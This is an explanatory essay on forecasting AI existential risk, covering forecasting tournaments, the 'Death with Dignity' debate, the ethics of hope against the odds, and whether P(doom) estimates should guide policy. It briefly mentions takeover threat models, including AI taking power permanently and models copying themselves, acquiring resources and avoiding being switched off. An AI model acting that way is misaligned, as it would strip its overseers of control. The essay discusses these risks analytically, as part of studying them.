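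The two groups' short-run forecasts were about equally accurate, although their median forecasts for extinction differed by a factor of six. At the group level, then, short-run accuracy was apparently unrelated to views about extinction. Karger had half expected this, because people who disagreed about the long-run risk had made surprisingly similar short-run forecasts, and similar forecasts end up about equally accurate. The institute is waiting for the questions that resolve by 2030 to find out whether people who forecast well over five to eight years see extinction differently.

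Two other pieces of evidence conflict. Participants who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower risks of extinction from every source, but people with typical views may find it easier to predict their colleagues' answers, which is a different skill from predicting events. A reader of the institute's announcement noted that some forecasting groups with outstanding records, such as Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. He added that this was a tiny sample and that he might have noticed it because he agreed with them.

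### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a three-year survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public for regular forecasts. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The definition required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Quoting "2050" without that condition overstates the panel's confidence, because someone who held both median expert views would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by then (half of 80%).

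In 2022 the tournament's experts expected advanced AI in 2046, and its superforecasters expected it in 2060. The newer forecasts are not directly comparable because they use different definitions and come from different people, but they are four years later for experts and 13 years earlier for superforecasters.

The panel's forecasts of AI progress may still be too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from an earlier round of the panel, says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters in the tournament made the same error, but the panel had had three more years to watch AI improve.

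The wording of one of the panel's questions also caused trouble. The question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description when the time came. The first report presented the answers as if they were probabilities of the three scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the error after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* pointed it out.

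The difference can be large. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 30% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to say it happened if it does, and 10% to say so if it doesn't. The share she expects on average is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10%, or 34%, but the share she thinks most likely is 10%, and both differ from the 30% chance she gives rapid progress.

### What capability forecasts can tell us about survival

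All the AI questions that have resolved so far concern what AI can do and what people spend on it. Whether humanity survives such systems is a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute examined it in another study, which brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. By Karger's estimate, they each spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and understood one another's arguments by the end, but their views hardly converged.

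The two groups did agree about capabilities. The concerned group gave an 88% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields, and the sceptics gave 90%. If practically all the danger comes from AI that powerful, the chance of catastrophe given its arrival is 0.20 ÷ 0.88, or 23%, for the concerned group, and 0.0012 ÷ 0.90, or 0.13%, for the sceptics. Almost all their disagreement is therefore about what happens after the technology exists. The tournament's AI experts and superforecasters were split in a similar way. Both expected impressive machines, but the experts gave a 25% chance that world economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

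If powerful AI were proven certain to arrive this century, the sceptics' risk estimate would therefore rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%, and the concerned group's from 20% to 23%. Someone who puts survival below 1% can't have based that figure on benchmark results. She needs a reason to think that people will fail to control such systems, and she can't get one from an AI's gold medal in mathematics or an expert's bad record at predicting it.

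The arrival date matters more than this arithmetic suggests, because an earlier arrival leaves more dangerous years before 2100 and less time to prepare. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a wider set of AI disasters over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The wider set also included a halving of the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly, about 2.7% would fall before 2100, more than 20 times their figure for catastrophe by then. Some of that difference comes from the wider definition, but they evidently expect most of the danger later. If progress is faster than they foresaw, they have a reason to expect some of it sooner.

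The participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would bring the two sides closer together. The best one they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. One candidate was whether an independent body such as METR, which tests AI systems, would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate of catastrophe to about 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance. Their current estimate of 0.12% should equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by probability, so a finding that models could not do this would have to lower it to 0.11%.

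## "Death with Dignity" and whether expecting failure defeats itself

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post on LessWrong announcing a new strategy for MIRI called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that MIRI had not solved how to align AI with human interests, that nobody else had a workable plan, and that humanity would almost certainly not survive.

Yudkowsky worried that people would find it hard to keep working when doubling the chance of survival would only take it, as he put it, from 0% to 0%. He suggested they instead aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. In one of his examples, researchers find signs of danger inside an AI and warn its developers, who carry on anyway. Everybody still dies, but with more dignity than if nobody had looked. He measured dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival, so a project that doubles the odds earns one bit of dignity.

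### How much of it was a joke

The post ends with an imagined reader asking whether it is an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!", adds that the post previews what he might need to say later, and tells readers to choose what to believe by working out what is true. A MIRI colleague wrote in the comments that only the title and that answer were jokes, and said that Yudkowsky and Soares had endorsed this explanation. Jeffrey Ladish also took most of the post seriously in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, because he had heard Yudkowsky say nearly all of it on other days.

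It was not MIRI policy either. The colleague said that MIRI doesn't tell its researchers what to believe about doom or how to motivate themselves. He had surveyed them a year earlier, but only five replied, and they put p(doom) at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

Yudkowsky's own figure is hard to determine. If doubling it takes it from 0% to 0%, with both rounded to the nearest whole per cent, it must be below 0.25%. The colleague would have been astonished to hear him say 1 in a billion, but didn't find 1 in 100,000 absurd in the same way. The gap between 0.25% and 1 in 100,000 is about 8 bits. Yudkowsky could leave the figure vague because he counted progress in bits, and a project can double the odds whatever they were to begin with.

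### What one bit is worth

The number of lives that one bit saves on average depends on the starting chance. This table includes only the 8 billion or so people alive now.

| Chance before | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.3 billion |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 | 650 million |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 | 78 million |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 8 million |
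| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 50 million | 0.000001 | 80 |

A project that raises survival from 50% to 66.7% earns the same dignity as one that raises it from 0.1% to 0.2%, but the first saves about 167 times as many lives in expectation.

Bits are a sensible measure for a group whose efforts add up. Suppose ten projects each double the odds, starting from a 0.1% chance. Together they multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the chance to 50.6%. Each project contributes one bit, but in percentage points the first to finish contributes 0.1 and the last contributes 16.7, even though they could have finished in any order.

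People who disagree about the danger can also roughly agree on how much a research success is worth if they measure it in bits. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, rejected most of the post's factual claims but liked its measure for this reason. He imagined a success that cut his own estimate of doom from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. That is a gain of ten percentage points by Christiano's estimate and one by Yudkowsky's, but in log-odds it is 1.2 bits for Christiano and 1.0 for Yudkowsky.

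Christiano also described a model in which progress does come in bits. Suppose humanity survives only if the quality of alignment research passes some threshold. If *q* is the expected quality, *t* is the threshold, and the uncertainty about quality has a particular shape (the logistic distribution), then with suitable units

chance of survival = 1 ÷ (1 + 2^(t − q)).

Each unit of quality doubles the odds, wherever the threshold is. One more unit raises the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% when research is 10 units short of the threshold, and from 50% to 66.7% when research is level with it.

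The result depends on that shape. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve instead, progress of half a standard deviation adds 1.2 bits when the chance of survival is 50% and 2.3 bits when it is 0.1%, so the same research would earn more dignity in the more desperate situation.

The argument that efforts add up is also weaker if few people contribute. Yudkowsky expected that a handful of projects would add a few bits and that everyone would then die. Three bits would raise a 0.1% chance of survival to only 0.8%.

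Averaging bits can lead to bad decisions about risky projects. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1%. A safe project would certainly add one bit. A long shot has a 10% chance of adding eight bits and otherwise adds nothing, so on average it adds 0.8. The safe project seems better, but it gives humanity a 0.2% chance of survival, while the long shot gives it

0.10 × 20.4% + 0.90 × 0.1% = 2.1%.

The long shot is about ten times as good. Averaging the probabilities and then converting the average to bits avoids this mistake.

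### Planning for a convenient world

Yudkowsky wanted people to stop basing plans on unlikely assumptions. Someone might argue that if her scheme can't work, everyone will die anyway, so she may as well assume that it will. He replied that people rarely make only one such assumption, and keep assuming away each new unwelcome fact. If each assumption has a 20% chance of being true, a plan that needs five of them works in about 1 world in 3,000.

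Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepted this advice despite disagreeing with much else. He argued that even if alignment turns out to be easy, a person who bets on one way for it to be easy will probably pick the wrong one. Suppose there are ten such ways, each with a 1% chance of being the true one. A plan designed for one of them, with a 50% chance of working if that one is true, has a 0.5% chance of saving humanity. General preparation, such as a skilled and trusted research team, might have only a 10% chance of working in each of the ten cases, but it has a 1% chance of saving humanity overall.

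Ladish adds an exception. He expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and he thinks it reasonable to work on one of them even if the others will probably fail. A researcher who assumes that governments will give her enough time may be assuming something every successful plan requires. But only her own plan requires AIs to happen to think in the one way her method can handle.

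Yudkowsky also warned against relying on luck. He wrote that when someone is fundamentally wrong about rockets, her rocket usually explodes sooner than expected rather than flying better. That is a fair point about rockets, but it does little to support a chance of survival as low as 0.1%, because a bad surprise can lower that chance by at most 0.1 percentage points and a good one can raise it by far more. If nine surprises in ten reduced the chance to zero and the tenth raised it to 10%, the average would be 1%, ten times the original figure. His estimate would withstand this objection only if it already allowed for such surprises.

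### The charge that pessimism defeats itself

Many readers thought the post would do harm. In one popular reply, a reader called its attitude tantamount to giving up and doubted he would fight nearly as hard for dignity as for a wonderful future. Another said the post had brought him to tears. But one decided to try to solve alignment himself because he now realised the experts had no plan. People who comment on a post are not a random sample of its readers, so we can't tell from these replies whether it increased or reduced effort overall.

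Yudkowsky said he was trying a little less hard. He had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, because extra effort made the most difference then. Critics could take this as proof that low odds reduce effort. It could also be a sensible way to divide limited energy over a lifetime.

Ladish kept Yudkowsky's strategy but wanted a different frame of mind. "Dying with dignity" made him think of terminally ill patients who have accepted death. He preferred "playing to your outs", an expression from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly should work out which cards could still win her the game, rather than try to lose by less. She should then play as if one of those cards may come, while knowing that it probably won't. For AI, Ladish thought that much of the work would be finding such outs, for instance by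 recruiting exceptional researchers or looking for policies that buy time. He found hope useful and thought it compatible with a low chance of success.

The difference between Yudkowsky and Ladish may be only one of temperament. According to *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" but in 80 seconds*, people discouraged by low odds can change their psychology, their beliefs or their goals. Changing one's psychology would be best but is hard. Yudkowsky changes the goal, from survival to raising the log-odds of survival. Ladish keeps survival as the goal and tries to change how he feels about the odds.

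Christiano disputed the odds themselves. He agreed that AI could well take power from humanity permanently and that governments might respond badly, but he called many of Yudkowsky's claims overconfident. He argued that researchers can learn a lot from experiments and from failures in weaker systems, even if they must get the first critical attempt right. He also considered MIRI's failures little evidence of how hard the problem is, because society had put very little effort into it and he thought MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve.

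Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, went further in *Success without dignity*. He gave humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He wrote that most successful human projects look like "dumpster fires" from close up. Flawed protection can still work, as when someone sleeps under a mosquito net with holes in it and doesn't get malaria. He didn't mean this as reassurance. An extra bit, which doubles the odds of survival, saves far more lives in expectation if humanity's chances are in the middle range than if they are near zero.

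The starting chance also affects which work people choose, so people who agree on the number of bits may still disagree on what to do. Karnofsky thought that those who expect doom without a miracle tend to value only two things, gaining time and finding brilliant people with unexpected ideas. Someone who shares his own outlook will also value better security, standards for AI companies and a good reputation with officials. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared the optimist and the pessimist to two survivors of a plane crash at sea who disagree about how far away the shore is but agree that they should swim west. But if the shore is a thousand miles away, they may do better to float and save their strength for signalling to a passing ship.

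Critics also feared that extreme numbers would drive people away. One reader said that his brother had dismissed the danger from AI because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist with a cult following. Yudkowsky replied that he had tried for some time not to frighten people, and it hadn't worked. He also thought that humanity would be more likely to survive if people discussed the danger openly. MIRI defended its blunt style similarly in its 2024 communications strategy. It accepted that people might discount its message or stop inviting it in the short term, but expected a reputation for plain speaking to help in the long run.

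The third fear was that people without hope would do something reckless. Yudkowsky replied that crude or violent schemes almost never work and usually make matters worse. He added that lying would destroy people's ability to cooperate if a real opportunity arose. Ladish agreed that a low chance of success doesn't justify bad plans.

This reply is right about most schemes, but a very low estimate can still make a terrible gamble look attractive. Suppose a scheme has a 1% chance of saving humanity and otherwise makes doom certain. Someone who puts the present chance of survival at 0.1% will think the scheme multiplies it by ten, a gain of 3.3 bits. If the true present chance is 10%, the scheme cuts it by nine-tenths. Using log-odds doesn't prevent this mistake. Avoiding it requires doubting both the 0.1% and the 1%, and Yudkowsky did doubt estimates of the second kind. He wrote that in a field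 like this, a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working has, in practice, a 0% chance.

Yudkowsky never recommended giving up. In the transcript of a follow-up session for the podcast Bankless, the host asked him about a MIRI executive's remark that they had given up hope "but not the fight". Yudkowsky asked what else there was to do, and said that people without good ideas should pursue their mediocre ones until the world ends, since nothing better is available. He was asking for steady work that doesn't depend on expecting to win. Whether most people can work that way is a psychological question.

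### When belief and effort feed each other

The charge of self-defeat combines three claims:

- Believing that success is unlikely reduces effort.
- Less effort makes success less likely.
- People should therefore believe that success is more likely.

Someone could accept the first two claims and reject the last. A smoker may sleep badly after reading her true risk of cancer, and poor sleep may harm her health, but neither is evidence that her risk is lower. She could look for a calmer way to live with the true figure.

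The last claim has a stronger case when believing a forecast changes the chance of success. Suppose a project needs volunteers from a town of 1,000 people. Its chance of success is 2% if nobody helps and rises steadily to 40% if everyone does. Each person will help only if she thinks the chance is at least 10%. If everyone expects 2%, nobody helps and the chance stays at 2%. A forecast of 40% would also be accurate if everyone believed it, because they would all help. In either case, nobody has a reason to change her behaviour.

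Two such outcomes exist only when the numbers are right.

| Chance with no help | Chance with full help | Chance people require before helping | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 10% | 2% or 40% |
| 2% | 40% | 1% | 40% only |
| 2% | 8% | 10% | 2% only |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% or 0.3% |

In the second row, pessimism is harmless because people will help even at very low odds. In the third, optimism doesn't last, because even a full effort disappoints the volunteers and they leave. The last row has two stable outcomes, but if everyone believed in the better one, the true chance would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. More generally, if effort rises smoothly with belief, there can be two stable outcomes only if, at some level of belief, one extra percentage point of belief brings in enough effort to raise the true chance by more than one point.

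For AI, it isn't clear that hope increases effort. A company confident that its AI is safe may test it less, and a government that expects a good outcome may see no need for rules. If more hope leads to less care, only one forecast in the model can come true, and making people more hopeful lowers the chance of survival. Concern about how pessimism affects researchers should therefore extend to how optimism affects the people who supervise them.

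The volunteers are wrong to look only at the overall chance, because they should decide whether to help by how much difference they would make. Each of them adds 0.038 percentage points, whether the chance is currently 2% or 39%. If that is enough to justify her time, she should help in either case, and if everyone reasons this way, the bad outcome is no longer stable. Similarly, a doctor does more good at a struggling clinic whose chance of success she would raise from 2% to 3% than at a hospital that will succeed 90% of the time with or without her.

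This rule doesn't always get a group out of the trap. Take the ten projects that each add one bit to a 0.1% chance, and suppose each team will start only if it can add at least one percentage point. A team working alone would add 0.1 points, so it doesn't start, but a team that expects the other nine to go ahead would add 16.7 points, so it does. All ten teams can therefore reason correctly and still not start. To start, they need good reason to expect the others to take part, and a more optimistic forecast of survival would help only by giving them that reason.

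### Resolving against the odds

The best-known argument for believing in success comes from the philosopher William James. In the late nineteenth century he imagined a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a dangerous leap. The climber will probably make it if he trusts himself, but if he hesitates and thinks about falling, he will lose his nerve, jump badly and fall. James concluded that the climber would be wise to believe he can make the leap, because believing it helps to make it true.

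Suppose the climber has a 90% chance of making the jump if he is confident and a 40% chance if he is afraid. Either estimate will be accurate if he believes it, so he can choose the higher one without deceiving himself. But if the gap is 30 metres wide, confidence won't get him across, and he should spend his time looking for another way down.

Humanity's survival, unlike the leap, doesn't depend on one person's nerve. A researcher who becomes more confident hardly changes humanity's chance, so her higher estimate doesn't make itself true. Unlike the climber, who has nothing left to check, she may also stop looking for flaws in her method once she becomes sure it works, and looking for flaws is much of her job.

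*Belief and Difficult Action*, by the philosopher Berislav Marušić, applies a similar idea to resolutions and promises that people have evidence they will probably fail to keep. Suppose a man resolves to give up smoking, although most people like him start again. He seems to ignore the evidence if he believes he will succeed, but his decision hardly seems serious if he believes he will probably fail. A promise to somebody else raises the same problem about sincerity.

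Marušić's book *Evidence and agency* argues that the man can rationally believe he will do it, even against the evidence, if it is important to him. The man could avoid the problem by promising only to try, but Marušić considers this bad faith, according to *Evidence, agency and bad faith*, his interview with 3:16AM. Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint in 2008 about people who set out to try rather than to win.

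Even if Marušić is right, his argument, like Levi's about deliberation, covers only a person's own actions. A researcher could use it to justify believing that she will keep working on alignment for ten years, but not that humanity will survive.

Other philosophers think the smoker can seriously decide to quit without believing that he will succeed. He can hope to succeed while accepting that he probably won't, and that hope can still lead him to throw away his cigarettes, avoid smokers and plan for bad days. Ladish wanted to keep this kind of hope, which leaves the estimated chance of success unchanged. Yudkowsky objected on the practical ground that people who set their hearts on survival would be tempted to misjudge their chances.

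The philosophers Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul think belief may resist evidence a little more. In *Grit* (2018), they observe that people often abandon long-term goals because setbacks convince them that they will fail. Examples in their 2016 draft include a writer rejected by yet another journal and a candidate who has failed a physical test. People who persevere respond to the same setbacks in ways that preserve their confidence. Morton and Paul call this "epistemic resilience" and argue that it can be rational, although many displays of grit are not.

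One way to be resilient is to wait for stronger evidence before revising an estimate. Suppose a novelist starts with a 25% chance of finding a publisher, and each rejection multiplies her odds by 0.8. Her calculated chance is 21% after one rejection and 10% after five. A gritty novelist might keep her estimate at 25% through the first few rejections, so that one bad week doesn't make her quit, but she should eventually accept the 10%. If she still says 25% after twenty rejections, when the calculated chance is 0.4%, Morton and Paul don't need to defend that as resilience.

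They add that grit may be irrational for people who face severe poverty or oppression. Someone who would be badly harmed by wasting a year has more reason to respond quickly to bad news. The same applies to AI safety if there is little time left, because time spent on a failing approach can't be spent on a better one. MIRI responded to bad news by turning from research to policy, and it continued its efforts.

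*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that Morton and Paul neglect the agent's freedom, and so have trouble connecting her thinking before she commits with her thinking afterwards. If the novelist judges her chances strictly the day before she starts and leniently the day after, she can reach two different estimates from the same evidence. Anyone deciding whether to fund her will also want the strict estimate.

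In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008), Yudkowsky advised people to aim at winning without inflating their estimate of the odds, which differs from all of these views. He argued that people who persuaded themselves they would probably succeed might make little effort and lose. He thought faith in success, like certainty of failure, was a way to escape an uncomfortable tension.

Yudkowsky's 2022 post keeps the ban on inflated estimates but relaxes the demand to win. In 2008 he had complained that someone can succeed at "making an extraordinary effort" and still fail to solve the problem. Someone can also gain dignity and still fail to save the world, yet he now told people not to set their hearts on anything more than dignity. This is partly defensible, because dignity depends on how much a project really improves the odds, so hard work on a useless idea earns none. But his advice does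 seem to have changed. The new advice also fits badly with his earlier view, as Salamon recalled it in 2013, that it is hard to do first-rate research while expecting a 1% chance of success.

### Evidence from founders, inventors and climate messages

People who start difficult projects tend to overrate their chances of success. In a survey published in 1988, Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg asked 2,994 new American business owners how likely their own businesses, and others like them, were to succeed. For their own business, 81% put the chance at 7 in 10 or higher, and 33% put it at 10 in 10. Only 39% put the chance at 7 in 10 or higher for businesses like theirs.

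This could mean that people need high hopes to start a company. But people who judged their chances correctly may have decided not to start one, so the survey would have missed them. The owners who did answer had already committed themselves, which may have made them more hopeful. The survey therefore can't show that optimism increased anybody's effort or success.

Thomas Åstebro's research on a Canadian programme that graded inventions comes closer to the question, because the inventors received a forecast and then decided whether to continue. According to Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, about half of those whose grade clearly predicted failure gave up, while 47% carried on and, on average, doubled their losses before stopping. Of 411 inventions with the lowest grade, five reached the market and none succeeded.

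So unfavorable forecasts probably make many people stop, although nobody assigned the grades at random. These inventors were right to stop, because the forecasts were accurate and they could use their money elsewhere. An AI researcher who gives up because a forecast is too low makes a serious mistake. Even if the forecast is accurate, she may have no better use for her time, since no other project would protect her from the same disaster.

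The largest experiment on gloomy messages was published in 2024 by Madalina Vlasceanu and an international team. They compared 11 short interventions about climate change with a control condition, using 59,440 participants in 63 countries. They measured belief in climate change, support for policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort at a tedious task that funded tree planting. An intervention designed to provoke negative emotions increased sharing the most, by 12.1%. No intervention increased effort at the tree-planting task, and several reduced it.

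Gloom can therefore make people spread a message without making them work harder. But the experiment is only a rough guide to the effects of Yudkowsky's post. It tested how frightening information about the climate affected a few minutes of dull work by members of the public, which is quite different from how a 0.1% chance of survival might affect a career in research. The effects were also mostly small, and largely limited to people who already accepted that the climate is changing.

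Research on messages about AI has so far concentrated on what worries people. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three survey experiments in which 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater worry. This is some evidence against the fear that talk of extinction distracts the public from immediate harms. It doesn't show whether hearing "99.9% doom" leads anyone to take up safety work or abandon it.

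To test that, researchers could tell people who are choosing a career that the chance of survival is 0.1%, and tell only some of them how much an additional researcher might increase that chance. If the people who heard both worked more on AI safety over the following year, the discouragement would come from leaving out the difference a person can make, and nobody would need to raise the estimate to keep people working.

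## Arguments for and against stating one overall number

Yudkowsky, Ladish and Christiano disagreed about what to do with a low estimate of survival. Other people doubt that anyone should give an overall estimate at all, and this dispute is older than the debate about AI. In 2003 the British astronomer Martin Rees published *Our Final Century*, which gave our present civilisation no better than an even chance of lasting until 2100. (His working title ended in a question mark, but his British publisher removed it.)

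The physicist David Deutsch objects to this kind of forecast in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he distinguishes prediction from prophecy. According to a Times Higher Education review of the book, a prediction draws on present knowledge, while a prophecy comes from failing to imagine future knowledge. We can calculate the odds in Russian roulette because we know how many chambers the gun has, and nothing the player discovers will change those odds. But the fate of civilisation depends on vaccines, safeguards and institutions that nobody has thought of yet. Deutsch concludes that we don't know the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities.

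In *The Bright Side*, a book extract, Deutsch uses the example of the Moon landings, for which President Kennedy said in 1962 that the rocket would need metal alloys nobody had invented. Deutsch thinks reasonable people could still expect that the mission could succeed, but that this expectation "was not a judgment of probability". They only had to see that no law of physics ruled it out, that the goal was good and that it was the right time to try. He adds that a problem can be hard without being unlikely to be solved. Mathematicians often solve hard problems because the difficulty attracts them, and may never try easy ones that are dull.

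He is right that difficulty alone doesn't determine probability, because effort also matters. But the laws of physics also permitted a landing on Mars by 1970. To choose the Moon instead, Kennedy needed to think that a Moon landing was much more likely to succeed in the time available. Rees has said that the Moon programme succeeded because scientists already understood rocketry and the motion of planets, whereas much of the science needed for the American "war on cancer" was still missing. People could see that difference beforehand, and it was a reason to give the two projects different chances of success.

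Deutsch also retells the story of a condemned prisoner who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. During that year the king might die, or the prisoner might escape or find a convincing conjuring trick. Deutsch points out that even if each way out is unlikely, only one has to work. This is itself an argument about probability. Ten independent ways out with a 5% chance each give the prisoner a 40% chance of surviving, but ten with a 0.1% chance each give him only 1%.

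Undiscovered knowledge was only part of what worried Rees, since people may also fail to use knowledge they already have. In a debate with Deutsch, *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (Deutsch and Rees, 2015), he described himself as optimistic about technology and pessimistic about politics. In a later interview quoted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which he co-founded, he predicted a "bumpy ride" through the century and said we would be lucky to avoid some catastrophic setbacks.

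### Forecasting discoveries nobody has made

Some forecasts of research do much better than guesses, which suggests that people can sometimes assign probabilities to outcomes that depend on future knowledge. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would rise from about 60 to 65,000 in ten years, and engineers came close. He didn't know which inventions would make this possible. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, and companies plan around that rate without knowing which drugs will work.

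Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested such forecasts more systematically in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016). They forecast the costs of 53 technologies from many past dates, using only the data available at each date. The errors were about as large as their method predicted. The forecasts worked because the rate of past improvement was informative, even though the next improvement was unknown.

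Forecasts of a single new achievement have a worse record. Also in 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He had no series of similar achievements to estimate a rate from. Rees was in much the same position. Deutsch's objection is therefore a good reason to put little trust in the even odds, though it doesn't show that they are meaningless.

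Deutsch also objects to assigning credences to scientific theories. As *Book Review* explains, he rejects the idea that science progresses by moving credence in the correct theories towards 1. Newton's theory was a great advance on earlier ones, although relativity later replaced it, and with each step science could explain more. Someone could accept this and still give odds on whether a rocket will reach the Moon, because the rocket's arrival is an event, not a theory.

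Some of Deutsch's followers think that people can make decisions without probabilities. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* recommends proposing ideas, criticising them, repeating this roughly in proportion to how important the decision is, and choosing the idea that survives best. If several survive, the criticism continues. But a government may have to decide by Friday how to divide its budget between vaccine research and AI testing when both plans have survived criticism. It also has to judge how important each decision is, which depends partly on how likely each disaster is.

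### Are the estimates good enough for governments?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower case than Deutsch's. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they object to governments using forecasts of human extinction to restrict AI, for example by banning the open release of models, but not to academics or companies making such forecasts. In their view, a liberal state must be able to justify such restrictions to people who reasonably disagree. They look for a justification in past cases, in theory and in the judgement of forecasters, and find none.

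Car insurers can learn from past cases because next year's accidents will resemble last year's. Their estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data they use, but that is accurate enough for their business. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison classes proposed for AI, such as animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution. They say people can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligence or will lose control of it.

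A good theory can replace a long record of past cases. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Scientists can extrapolate from small asteroid impacts, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact it would take to ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable model for getting from a laboratory finding about misaligned AI to a "15% chance of extinction". Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a similar point by contrasting AI with COVID, for which researchers could build models from hospital data and test them against actual deaths.

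Without another basis, an overall number has to rest on the forecasters' judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no track record, including one on other questions, could show who is good at estimating rare disasters.

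Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and one who is equally good except that she never gives a probability below 1%. The two forecasters answer different questions, whose true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster had the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks.

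This claim is too strong. If both forecasters answer the same questions, the hundred million falls to roughly 140,000. Looking only at the rare events works better still. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, that is good evidence that her figures are too high. Researchers could therefore detect a habit of overestimating rare events, but they couldn't show that skill at forecasting rare floods or election upsets carries over to human extinction. On this point, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an excellent election forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year has given us no reason to believe it.

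They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. A forecaster who thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be right will score best by reporting the average, 0.505%. But that average is also the right figure to use in a cost-benefit analysis, so reporting it doesn't exaggerate the probability.

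### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

In Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), Shapira accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. This misses their point, since they accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events and object only that P(doom) estimates are unreliable. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, argued that probabilities for such events can be useful even for policy.

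In the comments on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander gave a reply that is harder to answer. He noted that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can know this. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asked whether the policies shouldn't also help if it is high.

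They partly anticipate this by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence about AI, and societies don't apply it everywhere. For example, a drug company has to show that its product is safe before selling it.

Another commenter on AI Snake Oil gave an example that he tentatively credited to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suppose we learned from a reliable source that aliens would reach Earth in twenty years. We would have no reference class and hardly any theory, but we would still prepare. The example shows that a government may act without a good estimate, but not how much it should spend or which freedoms it should limit, which are the decisions people want a number for.

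Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful because they can build up a track record, but they warn about definitions. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure. But the question defined "match" by performance in graduate exams, which they thought was weak evidence of whether AI could even replace workers.

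### Alexander's defence of rough numbers

Scott Alexander argued in the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that people lose information when they refuse to use numbers. A team of experts might report that a Mars landing by 2050 is "very unlikely". The same phrase would also describe reaching Pluto by then, or reaching the Andromeda galaxy, which would mean overturning known physics. Percentages distinguish these cases without everyone having to agree on a scale of adverbs.

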